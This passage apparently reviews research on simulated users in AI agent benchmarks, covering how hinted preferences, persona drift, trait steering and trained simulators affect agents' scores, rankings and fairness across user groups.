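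Users who hint at a preference need different responses from users who are still deciding. When Kim and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to help users discover what they wanted, its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Its responses were mainly clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Qwen3-8B, given the same prompt, offered concrete options and improved on creative writing. Showing a vague traveller a few flights is therefore sensible, since it can help both kinds of user.

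### Whether a hint has one right reading

A traveller who says "I never manage to sleep on planes" might want to avoid night flights, get a seat that reclines further, or take the shortest possible flight. If the answer key allows only the first reading, an agent that books a better seat on the night flight fails, although a human travel agent might have done the same.

An ambiguous hint does no harm when every sensible reading leads to the same choice. In an example from Qian and colleagues, the direct flight takes six hours and the alternative takes eight, including a stop. The direct flight is the better choice whether the user dislikes changing planes or only wants to arrive sooner. Benchmark designers could check whether the ambiguity matters by testing each plausible reading against the available options.

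Small ambiguities add up when a booking depends on several hints. Suppose a careful reader has a probability *r* of taking each hint as its writer intended, independently of the others. The probability of reading all *k* hints correctly is

r^k.

A UserBench booking usually has two to four hints. If *r* is 0.9, this comes to 81% for two hints and 66% for four. Some readers would still choose the right option by luck, but a perfect score may not be a fair standard for the agent. The score of people given the same hints and options would be a better one.

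The human checks in *CUPID* do not measure how well people can do the models' task of inferring preferences. A language model first picked out messages that might express each preference, and two annotators then marked those that did. One annotator's mark was enough to pass, and Kim and colleagues revised by hand the roughly 9% of histories that failed. Recognising a known preference in a message is easier than inferring an unknown one, so people might also score below 100% on the models' task.

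*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people infer the same preferences for a user as the benchmark assumes. In six travel scenarios, people saw a traveller's profile and two plans, one that met the original request and one that departed from it. When the second plan offered something the profile showed the traveller valued, the simulated user preferred it, as did six to eight out of ten people. When it offered something the profile gave no weight to, between zero and five out of ten people preferred it.

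People mostly agreed with the simulated user, but disagreed in about 30% of their judgments on the genuine trade-offs. The researchers had chosen scenarios in which a short profile made the trade-off clear. Agreement would probably be lower if the only clue were a passing remark about sleep.

When a language model scores an agent, the model's interpretation of the user's preferences can become the standard for a correct answer. UserBench avoids this in the final step by using a program to compare the agent's choice with the answer key. But GPT-4o generated the options under human supervision, and it also words the hints and decides which questions receive them. An agent that interprets remarks as GPT-4o does may therefore have an advantage. GPT-4o did get the highest score when agents could give only one answer, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.012, too small to show whether it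 had this advantage.

In *CUPID*, GPT-4o judges whether the inferred preference matches the true one. Its agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.769, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This suggests that GPT-4o can compare two written preferences, but it doesn't support the assumption that only one preference fits the feedback. A model loses points for inferring a different preference that fits the feedback equally well, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

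The *PrefIx* judges are given the user's setting, which the agent has to infer. A terse user, for example, might want a faster pace, fewer confirmations or shorter explanations. The judges' ratings of user experience correlated moderately to strongly with people's (0.52 to 0.78), but this does not show that people could have identified the user's setting from the conversation.

### The same preference in plain words and as a hint

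To measure how much hinting lowers an agent's performance, researchers would need the same user to express the same preference at the same point, once plainly and once as a hint. None of these benchmarks reports such a comparison. *CUPID* has a condition in which the model receives the true preference in plain words before it answers the request, but the model then also doesn't have to search eight old conversations, so the condition changes more than the wording.

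*InfoPO* revised the simulated user's prompt to reduce the user's mistakes and make it follow the rules more closely. The revision raised the average score across eight kinds of task from 0.552 to 0.563. Given the revision's purpose, and because only one of the eight tasks was UserBench travel planning, this small gain is little evidence about the effect of hints.

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) encouraged simulated users to give only vague directions on writing, travel planning and data analysis tasks. The share of task requirements that came from the assistant rose from 30.65% to 69.64%. Agents evidently fill in much of what a vague user leaves open, but these users also conveyed less information, so this experiment did not isolate the effect of wording either.

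*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lets its simulated user reveal preferences only through a fixed list of statements. The paper accepts that real users don't talk this way in order to control exactly what information the agent receives.

A similar design could measure how much an agent's success drops when a user hints at a preference instead of stating it. Researchers could stop a conversation just after the agent has asked about departure times and make two copies. The traveller would answer "No night flights, please" in one and "I never manage to sleep on planes" in the other, and the agent would then have to choose a flight without asking anything else. Any difference in success would come from the wording. If people who read the second copy also chose the wrong flight, at least part of the difference would come from the hint's ambiguity rather than the agent's failure to understand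 it.

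## Keeping a simulated user to its setting

In most benchmarks, a setting is a few lines in the simulator's prompt, such as an instruction to hint at a dislike of night flights or to mention a bag only if the agent asks about luggage. The model playing the traveller may not follow these instructions. If it mentions the bag unprompted in its first message, the score is labelled "reactive disclosure" but measures something closer to upfront disclosure.

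### Why a written instruction may not hold

The models that usually play users were built to be assistants. As *MIMESIS* points out, their training favours helpful and explicit answers, which helps to explain why they play agreeable customers. A simulator told to withhold information about the bag has to resist this habit at every turn. If slips are independent, a simulator that follows its rule on 98% of turns would get through 20 turns without a slip in only about two-thirds of conversations (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

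A simulator playing a curt traveller may start thanking the agent and suggesting solutions, or may reveal the price limit before the agent asks about money, and both mistakes make the task easier. Other mistakes can make the task impossible. If the agent asks for a passport number that the specification lacks, the simulator may invent one, which the agent then writes into the database. The simulator may also end the conversation before the agent has made the booking, which the ending check by Shim and colleagues is meant to prevent. If a benchmark contains both kinds of mistake, its average score could look plausible even though many of the individual results are wrong.

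In *PersonaForge*, a system that generates conversations for training agents, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for an extreme form of drift in which the simulated user stops giving directions and does the task itself. They flagged user messages longer than 1,500 characters, with an exception for pasted code, because 99.2% of real users' follow-up messages are shorter than that. This flagged 7% of sessions. A cutoff of 1,000 characters would have flagged 12%, and one of 2,000 characters 3%. The check is crude because it can flag long messages that a real user might write and miss a simulated user that solves the agent's problem in one short sentence.

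A strongly worded instruction can make a simulated user overdo its setting. *MIMESIS* cites a finding from RealUserSim, a benchmark based on real conversations, that hand-written directives lead models to exaggerate the behaviour, and that the effect depends on the model. An instruction to be impatient may therefore produce a brisk customer with one model and a furious one with another.

### How often models keep to a persona

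*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on a trait that appears in its persona but not in its task. Each of the 2,460 tasks gives the model a profile with hundreds of details, then an everyday errand in which one or more of those details should determine what it does. For example, a model playing a vegan has to choose dinner, but the errand doesn't mention veganism.

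The errands come in four forms: a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program. In the chat, which is the closest to a simulated user in an agent benchmark, the model plays someone asking an assistant for dinner ideas. The assistant keeps suggesting exceptions, such as salmon for one night. The model passes only if it refuses animal products throughout.

Of the 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept to its persona most often, in 84.7% of all tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash least often, in 50.5%. Fifteen models did worse in chats than in any other form of task. The median pass rate for food preferences was 81.2% in questionnaires and 49.3% in chats, although the two forms did not contain exactly the same scenarios.

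A fairer comparison uses the 140 scenarios that six OpenAI models completed in all four forms. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the six, scored 15.7 points lower in chat than in the questionnaire, while GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, scored about the same in both. Pressure from the other party in the conversation therefore seems to affect weaker models most. This matters for agent benchmarks because many of them use a small, cheap model to simulate the user.

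A simulator's answers about its preferences beforehand do not reliably predict how it will behave. Astra passed 119 of the 140 questionnaires but failed the matching chat in 13 of those 119 cases. It passed 80% to 89% of scenarios in each of the four test forms, but only 64.3% in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 37.9% in all four.

One successful conversation does not guarantee that the next will succeed. Huang and colleagues ran two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three times on every task. Each model's overall pass rate in chat barely changed between runs, but agreement between runs on which tasks it passed was only 0.46 for Sol and 0.47 for Luna, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of this variation may come from the simulated assistant or from the language model that judged the chats.

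Many tasks test three traits at once. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72.1% of tasks with one trait but only 40.8% of those with several. This drop could occur without any interference between traits, because a model that kept each of three traits independently 72.1% of the time would keep all three only 37% of the time. As Huang and colleagues note, showing that combining traits adds difficulty would require running the same scenario with one trait and with several.

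These failure rates do not apply directly to settings such as reactive disclosure, because the relevant trait in AgentPersonaBench appears within a long profile, while a reactive-disclosure prompt directly tells the simulator to mention the bag only when asked. The results are more informative about personas, which benchmarks often add to a prompt on the assumption that they will change how the user behaves.

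### Connecting the user to the environment

One way to stop a simulator from inventing facts is to let it look them up. In the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, the simulated user has tools that read a mock phone's state and change its settings. When the agent asks whether the phone has a signal, the user checks the status bar and reports the result. The simulator could still misreport what the tools return.

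Barres and colleagues reported simulator error rates of 16% in telecom, 40% in retail and 47% in airline tasks. The rates for critical errors, those serious enough to undermine the task, were 6%, 12% and 13%. The simulated user has tools only in telecom and works from the written instruction alone in the other two domains. The domains also differ in their tasks and instructions, so the tools may not fully explain telecom's lower error rates. Even a 6% critical error rate is large enough to matter when two agents' scores are only a few points apart.

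Building such an environment takes work, because someone has to program every state and every action available to the user. It also helps only with facts that a program can store. A simulated user can check with a tool whether its phone is in airplane mode, but no tool can determine how strongly the New York traveller should object to a flight at 8 p.m.

### Giving the user hidden background

Lv and colleagues instead have a language model write the facts before the conversation. The model takes a real person's request and builds a plausible persona, a task and a set of "connected memories" around it. For example, one simulated finance manager is working on an acquisition through an Irish company, with memories that cover the tax structure, a comparison with Singapore and Hong Kong, and the registration procedure. The simulator can reveal these memories over several turns and use them to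 answer the agent's questions, so it has less need to improvise.

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers created 40 personas and ran each with six versions of the prompt, for 240 conversations in total. They measured progressive disclosure by dividing the average length of a user's follow-up messages by the length of the first message. The ratio was 0.80 with the full prompt and 0.58 without the memories.

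Removing the personality, the character flaws or the behaviour settings alone had little effect on the ratio, but removing all three lowered it to 0.54. These parts seem to have overlapping effects, whereas the rest of the prompt did not fully compensate for removing the memories.

Lv and colleagues conclude that users without hidden background put all their information into the first message. The ratio is consistent with this, but it counts characters, not facts. A user without memories might write short follow-ups because it has nothing left to add. Recording which facts each message conveys, as Shim and colleagues' tracker does, would distinguish a user who reveals everything early from one who had little to reveal.

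### Scripts that a program enforces

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) divides control of the simulated user between a language model and a program. The benchmark has 101 tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. Each task has a version in which the agent receives the complete specification at the start and another in which a scripted user takes part.

A script contains an opening message, about 16 information slices (fragments of the specification), six probes and a closing message. A probe is a planned intervention that tests how the agent works with people. In one probe, the user changes a requirement halfway through. In another, the user asks the agent to bundle sensitive files, as if this were routine, to see whether the agent notices the danger.

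The model GLM-5.3 plays the user and decides when to use each item. It must release a slice when the agent asks for it, and may volunteer one when the agent clearly needs it. It may paraphrase slices but must quote the core of each probe word for word. Otherwise, it might soften the request for sensitive files with a remark such as "check that this is safe first", which would reveal the behaviour under test.

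The simulator logs the slices and probes it has used, and the program that runs the conversation checks this log against the actual messages. If a logged item's content is missing from the messages, the program treats the item as unused. If the simulator tries to close the conversation while items remain, the program rejects the closing message and lists them. When a script lets the user change something, such as editing a file, the program makes that change before the agent reads about it, so the agent can check the user's claim.

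The simulator's instructions also forbid it from inventing approval for a choice that the script does not mention. If an agent proposes an unscripted workaround and the simulated user politely agrees, the agent may reasonably take this as permission, build the workaround and then fail the final test. A simulated traveller who says "sounds good" to a fee that the script does not mention would create the same problem in a booking task.

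After each run, Claude Opus 4.8 audits the simulator separately from the agent, using the script, the conversation and records of the environment. It found no harmful deviation in 98.0% of audited runs. This standard is lenient because a deviation counts as harmful only if the simulator actively caused it and it damaged the agent's understanding or progress. In the four configurations that Liu and colleagues report in detail, the simulator stayed faithful to the script in 94.9% to 98.0% of runs.

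With the same agent software, Kimi K3's success rate rose by 8.9 points when the simulated user took part, while Hy3's fell by 7.9. The audit found harmful deviations by the simulated user in about 1% of Kimi K3's runs and 3% of Hy3's. If the audit is roughly right, these mistakes can explain only a small part of the 17-point difference between the two changes.

The method is laborious because every task needs its own slices, probes and checklist, followed by automatic checks, a trial run and human review. The script also leaves some of the timing to the simulator, which may volunteer a slice when an agent is visibly heading in the wrong direction but may not if the agent makes the same mistake silently. RealCLI therefore mixes reactive disclosure with volunteered help, and some agents can get more help than others.

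Other designs check each reply with a language model, which can judge meaning as well as wording. This adds at least one model call per message, and the checker can make mistakes too. *AcCoRD* uses such a check, yet its simulator failed to reveal about a quarter of the triggered preferences. Keeping a fact out of the simulator's prompt until the simulator should reveal it, as *COMPASS* does, is a safer way to prevent leaks.

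### Steering a trait inside the model

Scripts and checks control what a simulated user says, but a trait such as impatience or confusion has to show in every message. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He et al., 2026) controls such traits with TraitBasis, a method that changes the activations of the model playing the user, which are the numbers it computes while producing text. The method needs no further training.

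The method starts from contrasting examples, such as an impatient and a patient reply in the same situation. The difference between the activations for the two kinds of reply gives a direction, *v*, that corresponds to impatience. While the model writes as the user, the method shifts its activations, *h*, along that direction:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the trait. A larger value should make the traveller more impatient, and a value of zero leaves the model unchanged. To mix impatience with confusion, the experimenter adds both directions, each with its own strength:

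h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

A prompt can specify a "slightly" or "extremely" impatient customer, but how impatient that is depends on how the model interprets those words. The prompt may also have less influence as the conversation grows. Steering applies the same adjustment at every step, however long the conversation gets.

He et al. compared steering with prompting and with further training on examples of each trait. They tested whether a higher setting produced a visibly stronger trait, whether the trait lasted through the conversation, and whether two traits were both recognisable when combined. Steering did better than prompting on these tests.

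They then used the steered users to extend τ-bench into a benchmark called τ-Trait. Agents built on leading models of the time performed 2% to 30% worse on average with these users than with the ordinary simulated users. This wide range suggests that an agent's score with ordinary users poorly predicts how well it handles difficult ones.

Steering requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models that companies offer only through an online service. It also controls how the simulated user speaks but not what it says, so a confused traveller may never mention the bag unless the experimenter adds a fact tracker.

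Mixing traits is difficult for other methods too. *Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants* (2024) compared a separate model for each trait with one model trained on all of them. The separate models generally matched the intended traits more closely, especially when a trait was unusually weak or strong. The joint model came closer to the neutral profile on some traits, which suggests that it made unusual users behave more like average ones.

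A trait can also change something it was not meant to control. Simulators for recommender systems usually assume that a user's activity level affects only how long the user browses, while separate preferences determine what the user chooses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) challenges this assumption and notes that average satisfaction scores can hide the problem. In a travel benchmark, the equivalent would be an impatient customer who accepts the first flight offered despite a stated limit of $300, because the setting meant to change the customer's manner would also have changed a preference.

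### Training a model to be the user

The most expensive approach is to train a model for the role. Some of this work aims mainly to make the simulator sound human. *TRACER* (2026) showed annotators a real and a simulated conversation for the same user profile and asked which was real. They chose correctly over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when TRACER's trained simulator did. This test measures only realism, so a simulator could pass it while ignoring an instruction to withhold information.

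*MIMESIS*, from October 2026, also trains its simulator to show a specified behaviour. Its larger version has 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers first trained it on 21.2 million examples to predict what a human user would write next in a conversation with an assistant. This took 32 data-centre chips almost five days. They then trained it to reason privately before writing as the user, using 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they wrote their messages and what they thought of the replies.

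The 13 behaviours come from the same 2,155 conversations. GPT-5.6 labelled passages in which users made the assistant's work harder, then merged similar labels. The most common behaviour was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included insisting on something impossible, treating a false claim as fact, contradicting an earlier message and packing too many requests into one message.

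In the last stage, the simulator plays customers in support conversations of up to eight user turns. Two-thirds of these assign it one of the 13 behaviours, and the rest assign none. GPT-5.5 scores each conversation on four points: whether the behaviour appears (*e*), whether it comes at a suitable time (*p*), whether the user sounds natural (*n*) and whether the user stays consistent with the facts and policies of the task (*c*). The reward is

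r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5.

Suppose the traveller's assigned behaviour is to add requirements after the agent has made progress. The simulator earns a high reward if it lets the agent find a suitable flight and only then brings up the bag. The reward is halved if the traveller announces a plan to be difficult by adding a requirement. The penalty was needed because, at the start of this stage, the larger model described the behaviour instead of acting it out in 41% of its conversations. This had largely stopped after 50 of the 500 training steps.

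On held-out scenarios, the larger model's average reward rose from 0.647 to 0.875. Its score for showing the assigned behaviour rose by 0.32 and its score for timing by 0.36, while naturalness and consistency changed much less. In scenarios with no assigned behaviour, the simulator scored 0.98 to 0.99 for cooperation. It had therefore learned to be difficult only when asked, which it must do to play both helpful and uncooperative customers.

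However, the reward gives little weight to factual consistency. A simulated user with perfect scores for behaviour, timing and naturalness but zero for consistency would still earn 0.9. *MIMESIS* acknowledges that a high reward does not guarantee that the user respected every constraint in the scenario. In a benchmark with a single correct booking, a small inconsistency, such as two bags instead of one, is enough to make the agent fail.

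Each training conversation is also assigned only one behaviour, so the results do not show whether the simulator can combine two behaviours or express one at a chosen strength. Adding a new behaviour may require training the simulator again, whereas changing a prompt takes minutes.

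## What the settings do to scores and rankings

If an agent books the right flight for 70% of patient travellers and 45% of impatient ones, each figure measures its success with only that kind of user. A leaderboard that gives each agent a single score therefore also reflects its designers' choice of users.

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, on the same 375 customer-service tasks with seven different models playing the user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The lowest score came with GPT-5.4 mini as the user, and without that model the range halves, to between 72.0% and 79.6%. Each model played each task only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

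An agent's score can also depend only weakly on which model plays the user. Chen and colleagues report that in AppWorld-UL, a GPT-5.5 agent's score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across user models. Their prepared list of questions and answers probably leaves the user model few decisions to make.

### Three effects of a setting

A setting can lower every agent's score, change the agents' ranking, or change which ability the score measures. It can do more than one of these at once.

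When all agents lose about the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but their scores no longer predict how they would do with other users. Something similar happens in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), which tests assistants that watch what a user does and offer help unprompted. Simulated users accepted 49.5% of the offers from Claude 4.5 Sonnet when the same model played the user, and about 80% when GPT-5-mini or Qwen 3 4B did. Claude had the highest acceptance rate of the four assistants in all three cases, but the three simulated users give very different estimates of how often people would accept its help.

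The ranking of agents is less stable in *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-INTERACT* gave agents 75 programming tasks, first with full instructions and then with a simulated developer who starts with a vague request, inspects the work and gradually adds requirements. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent | Full instructions | Gradual, Opus 4.7 as user | Gradual, GPT 5.5 as user |
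|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 swap places when the user model changes, but GPT 5.5 leads by two tasks with one user model and Opus 4.8 by five with the other, so the swap may well be chance. There is better evidence that gradual disclosure lowers some models' scores more than others'. The two leaders lost about half their score, while Sonnet 4.6 lost hardly anything and rose from last place to third on the average of the two simulated users.

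A setting can change what a score measures with little effect on the score itself. Jain and Sandhu instructed simulated users to wait until the agent asked for information, but the users often gave it early. This lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average and raised it in some cases. In successful conversations with users who gave information early, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. A correct result in these conversations doesn't show that the agent would have asked for the information.

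### When two agents change places

Suppose agent A succeeds with 80% of cooperative users and 40% of uncooperative ones, and agent B with 70% and 55%. These numbers are invented. If a share *q* of users is uncooperative, each agent's overall success rate is the weighted average

S = (1 − q) × s_coop + q × s_uncoop.

| Share of uncooperative users | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 70% |
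| 20% | 72% | 67% |
| 40% | 64% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% | 61% |
| 100% | 40% | 55% |

The agents draw level when A's advantage with cooperative users exactly offsets B's advantage with uncooperative ones:

q* = (A_coop − B_coop) / [(A_coop − B_coop) + (B_uncoop − A_uncoop)] = 10 / (10 + 15) = 0.4.

If agent A scores higher with cooperative users and agent B scores higher with difficult ones, their ranking depends on the mix of users. An airline with few difficult customers should choose A, and a complaints desk should probably choose B. If A led with both kinds of user, no mix would put B ahead. The benchmark can't supply the share of difficult customers, but if it reports scores for each kind of user separately, readers can weight them by their own share.

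Estimating the crossing point precisely takes many conversations because it depends on four measured success rates. With 100 independent conversations per rate, A's ten-point lead has a standard error of about 6 points, and B's 15-point lead one of about 7. If both leads were off by one standard error in opposite directions, the true crossing point could be 15% (leads of 4 and 22 points) or 67% (leads of 16 and 8). With 1,000 conversations per rate, errors of one standard error would only move it to between about 32% and 48%.

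Variation between runs is large enough to matter. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model simulating the user on 34 retail tasks, three times each. The differences between the two models were no bigger than the variation between rounds, which had standard deviations of 2.9 to 9.5 points. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested 12 voice agents several times on each scenario. The share of scenarios in which an agent succeeded at least once was typically 44 points higher than the share in which it succeeded every time. Repeating the same tasks reduces this kind of error, but only adding more tasks can reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

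### One agent with simulated and real customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. Averaged over three runs, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviations were 1.2 to 3.5 points. Sonnet 4.5 may have played the customer better, or it may have seen the tasks during training, since it is newer than the benchmark.

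The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with people. To choose the tasks, they ran the whole set five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, working from written instructions.

On the 18 selected tasks, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and 50% of those with simulated customers, a difference of only about five points. The 67% to 76% success rates for simulated customers come from all 115 tasks, so they are not comparable with the 45.2%.

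Larger gaps appear at particular levels of difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues summarise them with a calibration error, adapted from a measure of how well predicted probabilities match outcomes. If h_i and s_i are the success rates with human and simulated customers at level *i*, and w_i is the share of human conversations at that level, the error is

ECE = Σ w_i |h_i − s_i|.

For US participants, this came to 15.1 points. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of human conversations on tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer, and in 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times out of five. Its success rate with humans was therefore higher than in simulation on the first group and lower on the second, so the two gaps partly cancel in the overall average but add up in the calibration error.

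This figure is probably inflated because the researchers compared people with the same simulated-customer runs they had used to select the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), so some tasks at the 0% level were hard but not impossible. If the researchers had run the simulated customer again on the same 18 tasks, the success rate would probably have risen at the bottom level and fallen at the top.

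The same problem affects a test of politeness. Words such as "please" and "sorry" appeared in 39% of the simulated customers' messages and 20% of people's, so the researchers told the simulator to use them sparingly. Success on the 18 tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 tasks moved to a different level. The new prompt may have caused some of these moves, but many tasks would have moved anyway, because a task with a true success rate of 60% produces exactly three successes in five runs only 35% of the time.

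Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group and judged who was at fault. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone caused 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Tests with simulated customers therefore depend more on whether an agent carries out clear requests correctly, and less on how it handles misunderstandings. Some of the human errors may come from the study itself, though, because a participant can misread an instruction sheet, whereas real customers know what they want to return.

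### Differences between groups of speakers

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most groups. The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age range the team could recruit in every country.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
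| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. The gap in success grew to about 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although that estimate is based on only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

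All the participants in the first American group were White and all those in the second were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The calibration errors are also imprecise, because forty people with four tasks each produce about 27 conversations per difficulty level, which gives each success rate a standard error of about nine points. A difference such as 15.6 against 17.6 means little, but the gap between the two American groups is based on more people.

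Changing the simulator's prompt made it match some groups more closely and others less closely. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 for Kenya and left it almost unchanged for Nigeria. The reduced-politeness prompt lowered the error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points and raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4.

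### Faulty requests

A cooperative customer can still ask for something impossible or leave out a necessary date. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes by introducing them into instructions that agents could otherwise follow. They began with 200 tasks on operating systems and databases and 150 that use online services, keeping only those that at least two of three older models had solved with complete instructions.

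The faulty instructions had four kinds of fault. An intention fault obscures the goal, and a premise fault adds a false assumption, such as a flight from an airport that has closed. A parameter fault omits or muddles a detail such as the date. An expression fault makes the wording ambiguous, as when a traveller asks for "the usual flight". Seven agents attempted the tasks with the original instructions, then with faulty instructions, both with and without the chance to ask questions. The table shows how much of their original score the agents lost on average when they couldn't ask.

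| Fault | Operating systems and databases | Online services |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | 44% | 18% |
| Premise | 41% | 34% |
| Parameter | 50% | 20% |
| Expression | 46% | 13% |

These losses partly reflect missing information, because no agent can reliably recover a missing date without asking. Every agent scored higher on the operating-system and database tasks when it was allowed to ask questions. With parameter faults, for example, Qwen3's score rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

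On online services, however, allowing questions lowered the average score under expression faults by 25 points. Bao and colleagues call this a "clarification paradox", but three of the seven agents account for more than 90% of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 64.3% to 5.3%, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 also fell sharply, while GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost about one point each. The researchers found that some agents stopped writing tool calls in the required format once they could ask questions, and others gave up early. For the agents with broken formatting, the score no longer measured how well they clarify a request. GPT-5.2 rose from sixth place to third in this condition, although its score increased by less than two points.

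Each simulated user who answered the questions had one of five decision-making styles. With "rational" users, who answer precisely, Qwen3 beat GPT-5.2 75.1% to 60.7%. With "avoidant" users, who hesitate to give details, GPT-5.2 won 59.6% to 53.8%. By the formula above, in a mix of only these two styles, GPT-5.2 would be the better choice only if more than 71% of users were avoidant.

This reversal is less certain than the one with invented numbers. Bao and colleagues ran three trials and give no margin of error for each style. GPT-5.2's scores elsewhere in the benchmark often have standard deviations above 10 points, partly because they combine different collections of tasks. The researchers also report a very weak correlation (0.138) between scores with avoidant users and scores with "spontaneous" users, who decide quickly. With only seven agents, the true correlation could plausibly be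 anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8.

### Simulated customers who expose more errors

Developers may care more about finding an agent's mistakes than about its score. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025; not the service-procedure benchmark of the same name) tested whether better-informed simulated customers find more of these mistakes. Each customer has a goal and a personality. The full version adds a business profile, such as an industry and a budget, and a piece of the company's own material, such as a catalogue entry.

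The researchers generated 150 conversations for each version with two agents, one that sells robots and one that serves an online shop. A language model scored every agent reply and then listed the distinct errors. The table gives the number of distinct errors, averaged over five rounds of error-finding.

| Customer | Robot sales agent | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 38.6 | 18.0 |
| Without the business profile | 29.0 | 14.4 |
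| Without the company material | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Real customers | 14.0 | Not tested |

Adding the profile uncovered 33% more errors for the sales agent and 25% more for the shop agent. In one conversation, a simulated farm business asked whether a delivery robot could work outdoors and how long it took to charge. The agent replied that the robot was built for outdoor use and charged in three hours, but it was mainly for indoor use and took five and a half. A customer with no particular business in mind asked only about the robot's general benefits.

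The counts are approximate. Measured against the lists of three human experts, the model's error lists had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, so roughly a quarter of the errors it listed were doubtful and it missed about a quarter of the real ones. The five rounds reused the same conversations, so they don't show how much the totals would change with new ones.

Real customers exposed 14.0 errors in 150 conversations with the sales agent, far fewer than the full version did and about as many as the version without company material. Shea and colleagues suggest that simulation may be better than human conversations for finding errors. That is plausible for debugging, but the full version would overestimate how many different errors customers run into. The human sample is also biased because the researchers kept only conversations of 3 to 15 turns, the range in which customers most often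 left their contact details. They describe the shorter conversations they excluded as mostly greetings, but some may have come from customers who left after a poor answer.

### Scoring agents fairly under a hard setting

A difficult user creates more ways for a conversation to fail through no fault of the agent. Most obviously, the agent may never receive a fact it needs. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents on health-record databases, the researchers reran conversations in which the simulated user had made a mistake. Omitting a condition accounted for 41.8% of these mistakes, and ending the conversation too early accounted for another 19.5%.

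A program that tracks which facts the user has conveyed can catch such cases, as in Shim and colleagues' experiments with difficult customers. Under reactive disclosure, the program should check only whether the user answered when asked, because supplying every missing fact would help agents that never ask. It takes judgement to tell whether the user failed to disclose a fact or the agent failed to draw it out. In SWE-Interact, about 12% of the failure labels were for a requirement that the user never gave, which Raghavendra and colleagues treat as a flaw in the simulator. But Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could add anything else, so some of these failures may be the agent's own. Tracking facts also adds at least one model call to each turn.

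A turn limit can also penalise the agent for the user's delays, as with the slow users in *COMPASS*. Designers can work out how many turns a perfect agent would need with each kind of user and set the limit so that it would almost always finish. They can also report results at two limits to show how much of a low score comes from running out of turns. But longer conversations cost more. GPT 5.5 cost $2.78 per task in SWE-Interact with full instructions and $9.84 with the simulated developer. A generous limit may also hide an agent's slowness, which real customers would notice, so the number of turns is worth reporting separately.

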